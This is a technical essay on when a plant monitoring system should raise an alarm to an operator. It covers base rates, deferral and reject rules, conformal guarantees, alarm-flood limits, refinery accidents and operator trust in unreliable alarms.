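Suppose the vessel's monitor raises three false alarms a day. A real fault occurs once in 100 days, and the monitor always detects it. Over 100 days, the monitor raises 300 false alarms and one real one, so its positive predictive value is 1 in 301, or 0.33 percent. Whether such an alarm is worth raising depends on the full cost of responding to it. The table compares a $200 check with the same check when it also takes $800 worth of attention away from other alarms.

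| Cost of each check | Threshold | Cost of 301 checks | Loss prevented | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 0.1% | $60,200 | $200,000 | +$139,800 |
| $1,000 | 0.5% | $301,000 | $200,000 | −$101,000 |

The break-even cost is $664 a check. At $200 a check, the alarm is worth raising if at least 30 percent of checks succeed.

When faults are rare enough, an alarm is probably false even if it comes from a monitor that misses no faults and flags only one healthy sample in 1,000. People tend to overlook how rare faults are and assume that a positive result from an accurate detector means a fault is likely. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024), which concerns damage to structures, describes this mistake, known as the base-rate fallacy.

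Stefan Axelsson made the same point about computer intrusion detection in 2000. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), most machine-learning detectors still flagged about 1 in 100 normal cases, and very few got that down to 1 in 1,000. At 1 in 100, the vessel would have 29 false alarms a day, and only about one alarm in 2,900 would be real, too few to justify even a $200 check of each alarm.

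Plants seldom know their fault rate well enough to apply the rule precisely. If engineers have recorded three real faults in 300 days, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from one fault in 34 days to one in 485. With three false alarms a day, anywhere from 0.07 to 1 percent of alarms could be real, a range that includes both thresholds in the table. Reducing false alarms is usually easier than improving the estimate.

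Individual alarms also differ from the average. Suppose 30 of the 300 false alarms involve a large residual, and 80 percent of real faults produce one.

| Residual | Share of alarms that are real | Net result over 100 days at $1,000 a check |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 2.6% | +$129,200 |
| Small | 0.07% | −$230,200 |

The plant should raise an alarm for the large residuals and only log the small ones, which do not justify even a $200 check. The rule therefore works best when engineers apply it to each anomaly's probability rather than to the monitor's overall record.

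### How a queue changes the cost

The $800 cost of lost attention depends on how busy the operator is. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard et al., 2026) analyses a system that either accepts a language model's answer or sends the question to a queue of human experts. The optimal rule is to send a question to the queue when the expected cost of a wrong answer exceeds the cost of the review plus the extra future cost of a longer queue.

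That extra cost has a simple form if no more cases arrive. Let w be the cost per minute of each unresolved case, and μ the probability that the expert finishes a case in any given minute. Adding a case that brings the queue to n then costs

wn / μ

Suppose an unresolved alarm costs $20 a minute and the operator needs an average of 10 minutes per alarm, so μ is 0.1. An alarm that reaches an idle operator adds $200 in delay. Including the $200 cost of the check, its threshold is 0.2 percent. An alarm that arrives behind three others adds $800 in delay, which raises its threshold to 0.5 percent. The alarm with a 0.33 percent chance of being real is therefore worth raising on a quiet shift but not on a busy one. *ALARM* (2025), which looks for anomalies in video, similarly found that fewer cases were worth sending to people when human labour was more expensive.

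Saketos and colleagues also address a problem that arises whenever a plant suppresses alarms. Their system gets feedback on whether the language model was right only when an expert reviews the case. If a few lucky results make the model look reliable, the system stops sending such cases for review, and the mistake goes undetected. Their method avoids this by using a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy until enough reviews have come back. The total extra loss, relative to a system given the accuracies from the start, grows only with the logarithm of the number of cases, provided that no accuracy is too close to the threshold.

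A plant could similarly check a random sample of the anomalies that fall below its threshold. But it could not rely on the same guarantee, because the proof assumes that experts are always right and that the model's accuracy does not change. The experiments used mathematics and medical questions, not plant data.

### The reject option

In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow introduced the best-known rule for when a classifier, software that assigns each case to a category, should decline to decide. If a wrong answer carries a loss of 1 and declining carries a loss of d, the classifier should answer only when its confidence is at least 1 − d. Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008) describe rejection as a third possible decision, used to express doubt.

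A plant monitor may also have three choices: do nothing, call a person or trip the equipment. Suppose a trip always prevents the loss, but a needless one costs F. The expected cost of a trip is then (1 − p)F. Calling a person is the cheapest choice when

c / (hL) < p < (F − c) / (F + (1 − h)L)

With c at $1,000, L at $200,000 and F at $50,000, the range depends heavily on how often people succeed.

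| Chance that the check succeeds | Probability of a fault at which to call a person |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5% to 98% |
| 90% | 0.6% to 70% |
| 50% | 1% to 33% |

If people are unreliable, the main effect is that a trip becomes the better choice at a much lower probability.

Chow's rule gives the lowest expected cost if the probabilities are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each category. This limitation is serious in a plant, where faults are so few that it is hard to check whether an estimated probability of 2 percent is accurate.

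Rejection can also be too expensive to use. *How to Allocate your Label Budget?* (2023) sets a ceiling on its cost, one part of which is the cost of a missed anomaly multiplied by the share of cases that are anomalies. For the alarms in the example, this is $200,000 × 1/301, or $664, the same as the break-even cost above. If a check costs more than that, ignoring every alarm is cheaper than checking every alarm. But a plant that can tell strong evidence from weak may still gain from more expensive checks, as it did from the $1,000 checks on large residuals.

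*RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) shows how a badly placed threshold can create unnecessary reviews. The system classifies surface defects in industrial products and sends a person every case with confidence below 0.90. In a test of 270 cases, it sent 237 (88 percent) for review, and they contained two errors. Reviewing only the 14 cases with confidence below 0.60 would have caught both, but this is clear only in hindsight, and the 223 correct cases between 0.60 and 0.90 don't rule out an error rate of about 1 percent in that range. Even so, people reviewed about 118 cases for each error caught, which makes sense only if an error costs at least 118 times as much as a review.

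Other results are more encouraging. In *Epistemic Uncertainty-Aware Defect Detection for Quality Control in Medical Device Manufacturing* (2026), the software reduced the risk from wrong decisions by declining to decide a fairly small share of synthetic cases. *TokaMind for Power Grid* (2026) classifies events on an electricity network. Its F1 was 0.696 when the software decided every case, 0.700 when people took 20 percent of the cases, and 0.750 when they took 37 percent. But these scores cover only the cases the software kept, so they do not show whether people did better on the rest.

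### Learning to defer

The reject option treats every human review as equally good. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed a more general method, learning to defer, in which the software also accounts for how well the person is likely to do on each case. They proved that the reject option is the special case where the person's expected loss is always the same. In their example, a model is poor at detecting an unpigmented form of melanoma. If the doctor is even worse, the model should make the prediction despite its uncertainty.

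Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that when all errors are equally serious, the optimal rule is for the software to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. They also give a method for training the classifier and the deferral rule together, using records that contain each case, the correct answer and the expert's answer. The method is "consistent", meaning that the best solution to the training problem is also the optimal rule, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model. Consistency does not guarantee that the method will work well with a short plant record.

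The equal-cost rule would be useless when faults are rare. In the example, a model that labels every alarm "no fault" is right 99.67 percent of the time. Under the rule, that model would never hand an alarm to an operator who is right 95 percent of the time, even though one missed fault costs $200,000, as much as 1,000 operator checks at $200 each.

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, account for some errors costing more than others and for limits on each person's workload. Their software estimates how likely each person is to be wrong on each case, then assigns the cases to minimise the total cost. In tests on fraud detection with nine simulated analysts, it reduced the cost of errors by 8.4 percent on average. They argue against training the classifier and the deferral rule together, because the classifier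 then performs worst on the cases that usually go to people, and it has to decide those cases when people are unavailable. In a control room, this could happen whenever an emergency occupied the operator.

The largest obstacle is collecting enough records of human decisions. Alves and colleagues' method needs only one person's answer for each case, whereas earlier methods for teams needed everyone's. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) further reduces the data needed by choosing which cases to ask the expert about. But a plant with one real fault every 100 days would take almost 14 years to record how its operators handled 50 faults. Simulator exercises could supply more cases, although operators in an exercise expect something to go wrong.

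Human accuracy also changes during a shift. In a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared fell from 82.7 percent in the early morning to 71.7 percent in the late morning (cited in Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, 2026). Mou and colleagues adjust the deferral rule using the expert's recent results, which improved accuracy in tests with simulated experts. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) instead tracks how much work the person has done and sets a lower and an upper limit on it. The workload method suits a plant better because a control system can count the alarms an operator has handled, while confirmation that a diagnosis was right may arrive days later or not at all.

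### What a conformal guarantee covers

Conformal prediction makes no assumption about human accuracy, but its guarantee is much narrower. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) states that if a monitor flags a sample whenever its conformal p-value is at most α, the probability of flagging a normal sample is also at most α, largely regardless of which model produced the scores. In Burger's version, an engineer sorts n scores from normal operation in ascending order and sets the limit at the score in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. With α at 0.1 percent and 999 scores, the limit is the highest score.

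This guarantee applies to healthy samples, not to alarms. Even if it held exactly, the vessel could still have three false alarms a day and only one real alarm in every 301 alarms.

The false-alarm guarantee also holds only on average across all the sets of normal data an engineer might have collected. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) gives the distribution of the actual false-alarm rate across those sets. With 999 independent scores, about one monitor in seven would exceed twice the intended rate, which is six false alarms a day for the vessel. With 9,999 scores, about one in 200 would.

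*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes how to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false. When most batches of data contain no fault, most of the flagged batches can still be false alarms. Suppose the software tests each day's samples together with a limit of 10 percent. Every flag on a healthy day is false, so the limit allows flags on up to one healthy day in ten, on average. If one day in 100 has a real fault, that allows about ten days with false flags for each faulty day. This would be far better than 300 false alarms, but only about one flagged day in 11 would contain a fault.

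*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) examines what happens when conditions change and these guarantees lapse. It tests 12 methods, four of them conformal, on seven engineering data sets. Each method was meant to give an interval that contained the true value 95 percent of the time. When the test data resembled the training data, the conformal intervals contained it at least 94.6 percent of the time on every data set. In conditions with little or no precedent in the training data, the average fell to between 40 and 75 percent for the 11 methods that always gave an interval. A monitor that flagged every value outside its interval would then flag 25 to 60 percent of correct values instead of 5 percent.

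One of the data sets came from an air-quality sensor on an Italian street. The researchers trained the models on data from before December and tested them on the following winter. Coverage fell in December and stayed low until March, so validation on the earlier months would not have revealed the problem. By contrast, *Calibrated Prediction Set in Fault Detection with Risk Guarantees via Significance Tests* (2025) reports that its conformal fault detector performed well on changed data. A conformal monitor may therefore still work when conditions change, but the guarantee is no reason to expect that it will.

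One method tested by Lawal and colleagues gives no interval when too little of the calibration data resembles the present case. When it was trained on a power plant's cooler hours and tested on the hottest, it gave no interval 95 percent of the time. If the monitor alerted an operator each time this happened, the operator would get an alert almost every hour of a heatwave. A single notice that the model was outside its range would convey the same information.

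Calibration data should also come from equipment that was not used to train the model. On simulated turbofan engines, the simplest conformal method covered 96 percent of values when whole engines were set aside for calibration, but only 90 percent when the same engines supplied both the training and the calibration data. A plant that trains a monitor on some of its pumps should therefore calibrate it on other pumps before using it on the rest.

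### Should an uncertain monitor always call a person?

It seems natural that software should pass a case to a person when it is unsure. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes the growing use of this approach where mistakes are costly, although the case may also go to a stronger model or wait for more data. Applied to a control room, the argument for always calling a person has these premises:

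1. When the monitor is uncertain, its own decision is more likely to be wrong.
2. The operator knows more about the situation than the monitor does.
3. The operator has time to investigate and act.
4. The operator has information that does not come from the monitor or its inputs.

If all four are true, the argument concludes, an uncertain monitor should always call the operator.

A monitor probably makes more errors when its confidence is low, and the two errors in *RobustDefect-LLM* were among the lowest-confidence cases. The other premises are true only in some situations.

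Operators often know more than the monitor. The vessel's operator may have ordered the feedstock change that made M drift, and can dismiss the alarm in seconds. But *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), which is about discrimination in decisions about people, calls deferral under uncertainty "far from a neutral fix", partly because uncertainty is concentrated in groups that are scarce in the data. In a plant, data are scarce for start-ups, unusual feedstocks and rare faults, and the operator may also have little experience of these.

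The value of h falls while an alarm goes unanswered. If a check costs $1,000 and h drops below 0.5 percent, the threshold c/(hL) exceeds 100 percent, so no probability of a fault justifies the call and only an automatic action can help. When there is time, waiting briefly before calling anyone can be better. Suppose two more minutes of data would eliminate two thirds of the vessel's false alarms but reduce h from 1 to 0.9. Over 100 days, the plant would then spend $101,000 on checks and prevent $180,000 of losses, gaining $79,000 instead of losing $101,000. In Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues' tests, waiting for several consecutive warnings sometimes cut costs by 20 percent or more, though in most settings it made no difference.

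The need for independent information is the easiest premise to overlook. If the operator can see only A, B and M on a screen, calling them adds little to what the monitor has already calculated. Madras and colleagues assume in their model that the person has access to data that the software lacks. A plant must provide those data, for example through a hand measurement of the level, and the alarm can help by naming the measurement to take.

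Even with independent information, someone has to judge which source to believe. In *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, Kim (2026) gave seven language models numerical summaries of simulated faults in the Tennessee Eastman process, along with a specialist model's diagnosis.

| Source of the diagnosis | Correct |
|---|---|
| Language models alone | 64.7% |
| Language models with the specialist's diagnosis | 77.4% |
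| Specialist alone | 83.3% |
| Best possible choice between the two sources | 92.8% |

In 140 of the 295 cases where the specialist was right and the language model had been wrong, the model did not accept the correction. The study did not test operators, so it is only indirect evidence about them. However, Kim cites a 2024 study by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which found that people and AI working together do worse on average than the better of the two alone.

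Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because none of them includes the cost of the operator's attention. Checking an alarm with a 0.33 percent chance of being real still takes $1,000 worth of that attention, even when the operator knows more, has time and can measure the level by hand.

The case for always calling an operator is strongest when the possible loss is very large. If a check costs $1,000 and could prevent a $20 million loss, the threshold is 0.005 percent, so almost any anomaly justifies a call. But other alarms in the same control room may signal losses of that size too, so diverting the operator from them also risks more. When several alarms need checking at once, the operator should start with the one where a check prevents the most expected loss per minute, which is phL divided by the time the check takes. With h at 1, a 10-minute check on the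 vessel's 0.33 percent alarm prevents about $66 of expected loss a minute. A 2-minute check with a 5 percent chance of preventing a $10,000 loss prevents $250 a minute, so it should come first.

The rule also can't be applied as usual when the plant is operating outside the conditions the model was built on, because p is then unknown. Calling an operator is reasonable in that case, but the call should say that the model may not be reliable, and there should be one call for each change of conditions rather than one for each unusual sample. The operator can then confirm the true level independently and decide whether to keep using the estimate until engineers have checked the model.

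## How many alarms operators can handle and how they treat unreliable ones

Operators already receive alarms from the rest of the plant, so during an upset they may never read the ones a monitor adds. Operators who have checked many false alarms may also respond slowly to the next one or ignore it. Whoever sets a monitor's threshold therefore needs to know how many alarms operators can handle and how they treat alarms that are usually wrong.

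### Which disagreements deserve an alarm

The American alarm standard, ISA-18.2, and its international counterpart, IEC 62682, both require that an alarm call for a timely response, but plants often apply this requirement loosely. In *Alarm Management By the Numbers*, VanCamp, who works for the automation supplier Emerson and votes on the ISA-18.2 committee, gives reminders and messages sent for information as examples of misuse. Another example is an alarm that stays on while the equipment waits for a technician, even though the operator has already acted, so the alarm list also serves as a list of outstanding repairs.

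Based on the standard, the CSB's accident report *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) adds that a plant could move a message to another system if the operator's only action is to pass the information on. EEMUA, an association of companies that own and run industrial plants, likewise separates alarms from alerts, events and prompts in *Alarm Systems* (2024), the fourth edition of its guide known as EEMUA 191.

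Whether a sensor disagreement passes this test depends on what the operator can do about it and how soon. The table applies the test to the example vessel, using illustrative times.

| Disagreement | What the operator can do | Time available | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| A has drifted, and the controller already uses B | Nothing | Weeks | Maintenance notice |
| A is drifting low and still controls the level | Switch the controller to B | Hours | Alarm, before the error uses up its safe allowance |
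| A and B agree, but both differ from M | Measure the level by hand, and cut the inflow if in doubt | Perhaps under 20 minutes | Alarm |
| M has moved after a feedstock change, and a hand measurement supports A and B | Nothing | Days | Notice to the engineer who maintains the model |

The residual A − M could be the same size in all four rows, so the choice of message can't depend on its size alone. It also depends on which transmitter is in control and whether anyone has measured the level. If the software switches the controller from A to B by itself, the second row becomes the first, and the alarm becomes a notice.

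One fault should also produce one alarm. If sensor A misreads, the operator needs a single alarm naming A as the likely cause, without two more caused by spillover from its error.

### How many alarms are too many

*Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (Institution of Chemical Engineers Safety Centre, 2021) collects the usual limits on alarms for one operator console.

| Measure | Target | Poor |
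|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per 10 minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any 10 minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | More than 2.5% |
| Alarms active for more than about a day | Fewer than 5 | More than 20 |

An alarm flood begins when more than 10 alarms arrive in 10 minutes and ends when the rate falls below 5 per 10 minutes. The target in the last row is another reason to keep slow drifts out of the alarm list, since five transmitters waiting until the next outage for calibration would be enough to miss it.

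These figures come from the 2016 edition of ISA-18.2, the IEC standard before its 2022 revision, and the 2013 edition of EEMUA's guide. EEMUA's 2024 edition still has separate tables for the long-term average and for the period after a major upset. A plant setting targets now should use the numbers in the current editions.

The evidence behind the limits is fairly thin. According to VanCamp, they rest largely on the practical experience of the companies on the committees, and researchers still need to test them against what operators can do. The IChemE Safety Centre justifies the target average by assuming that an operator needs about 10 minutes to assess an alarm, act on it and see the process recover. If every alarm took that long, an operator at the target rate would have no time for anything else, and at twice the target a backlog would grow all shift. The limits can work only if many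 alarms take much less than 10 minutes. They are reasonable warning levels, but not measured human limits.

The console's target of one alarm every 10 minutes allows 144 alarms a day from all sources. The vessel's monitor, with three false alarms a day, would use 2 percent of that, and 48 such monitors would use all of it. Setting a three-standard-deviation limit on each of 50 residuals gives more than 360 false alarms a day, which exceeds even the 288 a day considered poor, without counting the plant's ordinary alarms.

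Engineers can instead start with a fixed alarm allowance for the monitoring software and calculate how often each residual may raise a false alarm. If the allowance is 5 percent of the target, or about 7 alarms a day, spread over 50 residuals, each residual may raise one false alarm a week. That is one in about 20,000 healthy samples, whereas the three-standard-deviation rule flags one in 370.

An average alarm rate can also look acceptable while the operator is overwhelmed. VanCamp describes a console that averaged 16.5 alarms an hour, under the site's action limit of 18, although its rate was unacceptable for long stretches. The 1 percent limit on floods has the same weakness. It allows 7.2 hours of flooding a month, so a plant could meet it even if one operator spent almost a whole shift in a flood.

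### Floods at Milford Haven and Toledo

On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the number of alarms during the emergency made the operators' response less effective, and the control-room displays gave no overview of the process. A control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. Comparing the valve's indicated position with the flow through it might have exposed the error, but an alarm from that comparison would have appeared among all the others.

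Operators at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, faced an alarm flood on 20 September 2022. During a series of upsets, naphtha, a flammable liquid, overfilled several vessels and reached a drum in the fuel gas system. Two employees, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey, released liquid from the drum to the ground, where it formed a vapour cloud that caught fire and killed them.

The CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report into Fatal 2022 Fire* counts 3,712 alarms in the nearly 12 hours before the fire, including 765 from 203 sources in the last 75 minutes. The table converts these counts to the usual unit and compares them with EEMUA's guidance for upsets, as quoted in the accident report.

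| | Alarms per 10 minutes |
|---|---|
| A flood begins | More than 10 |
| EEMUA: "hard to cope with" | 20 to 100 |
| EEMUA: operators likely to abandon the alarm system | More than 100 |
| Toledo, average over nearly 12 hours | About 52 |
| Toledo, last 75 minutes | 102 |
| The same 75 minutes, counting each source once | 27 |

The most frequent alarm sounded 22 times in one minute. It signaled a high flow from another unit into the fuel gas drum, through a meter that normally measured only gas, so it was a clue to the source of the liquid. The CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it. The valve feeding naphtha to that unit stayed open until nearly 20 minutes after the fire began. An operator had also shelved, or temporarily removed from the active list, two high-level alarms on a tower that was filling with naphtha.

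The CSB concludes that deadbands and delay timers would have made the flood more manageable, and that the operators could then have stopped the naphtha. Six sources produced almost half of the last 765 alarms, so fewer repeats would have helped, but they may not have been enough. If every source had sounded only once, the operators would still have faced 27 alarms every 10 minutes, well above the level that counts as a flood. To reduce the rate further, the refinery would also have had to group related alarms or suppress more of those that did not matter in the plant's current state. It already suppressed some of them.

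Monthly averages had given little warning. The console met the ISA targets in most months of 2022, and the two months in which it missed them included start-ups. The CSB therefore asked ISA to add targets for individual alarm floods, such as a peak alarm rate. According to the CSB, Ohio Refining Company, which now runs the refinery, analyses floods daily as well as monthly and follows up whenever a console exceeds a set number of alarms in 10 minutes.

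A learned monitor could easily make an alarm flood worse, because an upset can push dozens of residuals past their limits at once. The monitor should then send a single notice that its model no longer applies, and otherwise raise alarms only for the few disagreements that could hide a hazard. At Toledo, one message that the gas meter's reading made no sense for gas might have been more useful than 22 high-flow alarms in a minute.

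### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

Even at a low alarm rate, operators have to decide whether to believe the monitor. Researchers separate two kinds of trust, following work by Meyer in the early 2000s. Compliance means acting on an alarm when it sounds, and reliance means taking no action while the system is silent. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, explain that compliance should depend mainly on the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are real. Reliance should depend on the negative predictive value:

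negative predictive value = correct silences / (correct silences + misses)

On this account, false alarms make people slower to act on alarms, and misses make them check for themselves when no alarm has sounded. Some experiments have found that the two effects are separate, but in others false alarms also made people check for themselves more. An operator who has seen a monitor raise false alarms may well doubt that it will sound when something is wrong.

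In a plant, operators get far more evidence about false alarms than about misses. Suppose the vessel's monitor detects only half of all faults. With one fault every 100 days, an operator would see a miss about every 200 days, compared with three false alarms a day. The operator would quickly learn to doubt the alarms but would need years to learn that the monitor misses so many faults. Engineers have to find that out by testing the monitor with artificial faults.

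### The search for a break-even reliability

If a monitor is wrong often enough, people may do better without it. To estimate how often, Wickens and Dixon (2007) collected 16 studies of people working with and without an imperfect automatic aid. They scored 35 comparisons from −2 to +2 according to whether the aid made performance significantly worse or better, then fitted a line to the scores against the aid's reliability, meaning the share of all events it classified correctly. The line crossed zero at 70 percent reliability, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 63 to 77 percent.

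Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the exercise for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA wanted to know whether its Conflict Probe, software that predicts when aircraft will come too close, was accurate enough to show on radar controllers' screens. Rein and colleagues kept nine of the earlier studies, added three, and measured how large each effect was instead of whether it was statistically significant. With reliability as a fraction, their line was

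effect = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

The effect is the difference in performance divided by its standard deviation, and it is zero at a reliability of 65 percent. The researchers resampled their 34 data points a million times and got a 95 percent interval of 39 to 72 percent for this break-even point. They found no reliable relation between the effect and positive predictive value.

The data cannot support a design threshold for a new monitor's reliability, such as a minimum of 65 or 70 percent. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), a paper on air traffic control, cites a similar figure, 67 percent, from a 2013 paper by Rein, as the reliability associated with better performance.

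Only two of the 12 studies found harm from an aid, and both came from the same research group and used similar flight tasks. Without those two studies, there would be no break-even point to calculate. Reliability explained 24 percent of the variation in the effects. One visual-search experiment found a very large benefit at 67 percent reliability, with an effect of about 3, while a flight simulation at 60 percent found a harmful effect of more than 2.

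The type of error matters as well, so a designer needs more than a single reliability figure to decide which kind to reduce. That flight simulation, by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, compared two aids that were both 60 percent reliable. One caught every event but raised many false alarms, and its effects on two measures were −2.2 and −2.4. The other raised no false alarms but missed 80 percent of events, and its effects on the same measures were −1.0 and +0.4. In an earlier experiment by the same group, at 64 percent reliability, false alarms and misses did about equal harm.

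The reliability figure also depends on which silences count as correct decisions. On recorded traffic from the Washington area, the Conflict Probe's best reliability was 96 percent when Rein and colleagues gave it credit for staying silent about every pair of aircraft that came within 25 nautical miles and 4,000 feet of each other, though many of those pairs would not have worried a controller. Without any credit for silence, its best reliability fell from far above the break-even point to far below it, at 19 percent.

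The same problem is worse in a plant, where almost every sample is healthy. Over 100 days, the vessel's monitor checks 288,000 samples and raises 300 false alarms, so it is 99.9 percent reliable measured across all samples, but only 0.33 percent of its alarms are correct. Software that never raised an alarm would be 99.99 percent reliable by the first measure, even if it missed a 20-minute fault.

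Most participants in these studies were also not experts in the task. Rein and colleagues suspect that an imperfect aid could more easily harm experienced controllers, who already perform well without one. One of the 12 studies, by Rovira and Parasuraman in 2010, tested certified air traffic controllers. An aid that was right 75 percent of the time gave a moderate benefit (an effect of 0.49), and one that was right 67 percent of the time made almost no difference (0.07). But the more reliable aid's errors were all false alarms and the less reliable aid's were all misses, so reliability may not explain the gap.

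### What people did in a simulated control room

Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments that come closer to process control. Their 256 participants, all students, worked in a simulated chemical plant. They ordered chemicals, which required mental arithmetic, while containers of finished product went through a quality check at about six a minute. For each container, an alarm system showed a green or red light, and the participant had five seconds to let it pass or send it for rework. Participants gained two points for each right decision and lost two for each wrong one, and they were paid more for more points.

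The alarm system always caught 80 percent of bad containers and wrongly flagged 40 percent of good ones. The researchers varied only how common bad containers were, from 5 to 81 percent, which changed the positive predictive value (the share of alarms that were correct) from 10 to 90 percent. Participants learned how often the alarms were correct from a practice round with feedback, and the researchers then told them the exact figures.

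In the first experiment, participants could not check an alarm. In the second, they could use a check that took about eight seconds, interrupted their other work and always gave the right answer. The check took about 14 seconds in the third experiment. In the fourth, participants had the eight-second check again but also had another task to do. The table gives the most common response to an alarm.

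| Share of alarms that were real | No check possible | Check possible | Check possible, extra task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Ignore | Check | Ignore |
| 30% | Ignore | Check | Check |
| 50% | About evenly split | Check | Check |
| 70% | Act | Check | Act |
| 90% | Act | Act | Act |

When only 10 percent of alarms were real and people had no way to check which ones, they answered only about 16 percent of alarms, so they presumably missed about five in six of the real ones. This was sensible under the experiment's scoring, because answering an alarm gained points on average only if more than half of the alarms were real. Below that, the best policy was to ignore them all.

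Of the 35 participants whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored nearly all of them, three acted on nearly all, and the other 16 acted on some and ignored the rest. When 30 percent of alarms were real, for example, this last group acted on 47 percent of all alarms. Acting on that share at random would be right 51 percent of the time, while ignoring every alarm would be right 70 percent of the time.

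A plant's costs are very different from those in the experiment. On the example vessel, a $200 check is justified once the chance of a real problem exceeds 0.1 percent, so ignoring alarms that are right 10 percent of the time would be a serious mistake, although participants were rewarded for it.

People responded very differently when they could check whether an alarm was real. In the second experiment, nobody ignored nearly all the alarms, even when 90 percent were false. Participants made the right decision on 98 percent of alarms when 10 percent were real, but on only 82 percent when 70 percent were real, because they acted on many of the more credible alarms without checking. Checking also reduced how much other work they did. The three groups with the least reliable alarms completed about 19 percent fewer chemical orders than similar groups in the first experiment.

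People again ignored most alarms when only 10 percent were real. Making the check longer reduced checking only slightly, but the extra task had a much larger effect. This suggests that the time a check takes matters less than what else the person has to do, at least when the check takes seconds. A plant that wants operators to check a monitor's alarms should therefore look at their whole workload before spending money on a faster check.

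The participants were also handling far more alarms than the standards allow. When 10 percent of alarms were real, the system raised at least 25 every 10 minutes, more than twice the threshold for an alarm flood. Checking them all, at eight seconds each, took about a third of the participants' time. A limit of one alarm every 10 minutes per console makes sense only because real alarms take much longer to resolve.

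Misses affected how people treated green lights, especially when checking was easy. In the second experiment, when the share of green lights that were correct fell from 98 to 93 percent, participants went from checking none of them to checking about 40 percent. With the extra task, they checked only about 9 percent after the same fall. The researchers saw no sign that false alarms reduced trust in the green light, but alarms became less reliable as green lights became more reliable, so the design could not separate the two influences well.

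The experiment's results are probably too optimistic about real checks. Measuring the vessel's level by hand takes minutes, requires sending someone outside, and can give a wrong reading. The least reliable alarms in the experiment were also right 30 times as often as the vessel's. The difference between conditions should still carry over. People paid far more attention to the same unreliable alarms when they had a way to test them.

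When operators cannot check alarms and a miss would be serious, Manzey and colleagues recommend a firm rule of acting on every alarm. Airline pilots follow such a rule for collision-avoidance warnings. This rule would be expensive on the example vessel, where 300 needless inflow cuts over 100 days would waste $1.5 million to prevent a $200,000 loss. The plant would have to reduce false alarms drastically before adopting the rule.

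### Alarms that state their likelihood

An ordinary alarm looks the same whether the evidence is strong or weak. A likelihood alarm, which researchers described as early as 1988, has several levels that show how probable a real fault is. Manzey and colleagues report that two of them found such alarms significantly improved decisions when people had no other information. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, a more recent experiment on subway security, compares a plain "danger" or "safe" signal with four graded levels and with a system that decides by itself. Its premise is that the best design depends on how reliable the automation is.

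Alarm levels need careful wording when faults are rare. Even the vessel's large residuals indicate a real fault only 2.6 percent of the time, so a label such as "danger" would exaggerate the evidence. It would be more accurate to tell operators that about 1 in 40 such alarms has been real.

Likelihood should also stay separate from priority. Plants normally set priority by the harm that would follow if nobody acted and the time left to act. VanCamp gives a usual mix of about 80 percent low, 15 percent medium and 5 percent high priority. An overflow with a 1 in 40 chance may deserve attention before a near-certain but harmless fault. If the monitor lowered the priority of every doubtful alarm, the operator could not tell an unlikely disaster from a trivial problem.

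The stated likelihood has to match the plant's own record, or operators will soon learn to ignore both it and the alarm. Engineers can count how many past alarms at each likelihood level turned out to be real, but with so few faults the count will be rough, and the data may support only two levels. Operators also need to hear the result of every check. Participants in the simulated control room judged the alarm system's accuracy quite well after 100 decisions, but they had heard a buzzer after each wrong one. In a plant, an operator who passes a suspect transmitter to a technician may never hear what the technician found.

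## How much time and reliability a human response can be credited with

An operator who doubts an alarm may answer it late or not at all, and even a trusted alarm takes time to act on. Before relying on an operator to prevent an accident, engineers have to estimate how often the response will fail and check that the operator has enough time to complete it. If there isn't enough time, the plant needs an automatic trip or some other protection.

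### Layers of protection

Process companies often make this decision with layer of protection analysis (LOPA). A team takes one accident scenario, estimates how often the event that starts it occurs, and multiplies that frequency by the probability that each protection layer fails:

accident frequency = initiating event frequency × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × …

Probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that a layer fails when the plant needs it. A layer with a PFD of 0.1 makes the accident ten times rarer.

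Suppose the example vessel's outlet blocks once in 10 years and the company tolerates one overflow in 10,000 years (both figures are illustrative). The layers must then reduce the overflow frequency by a factor of 1,000. If the operator's response is credited with a factor of 10, the high-level trip must provide the remaining factor of 100, which means a PFD of 0.01. If the response gets no credit, the trip needs a PFD of 0.001, which requires more sensors and valves or more frequent testing. Crediting the operator therefore saves money, which is a good reason to examine the claim closely.

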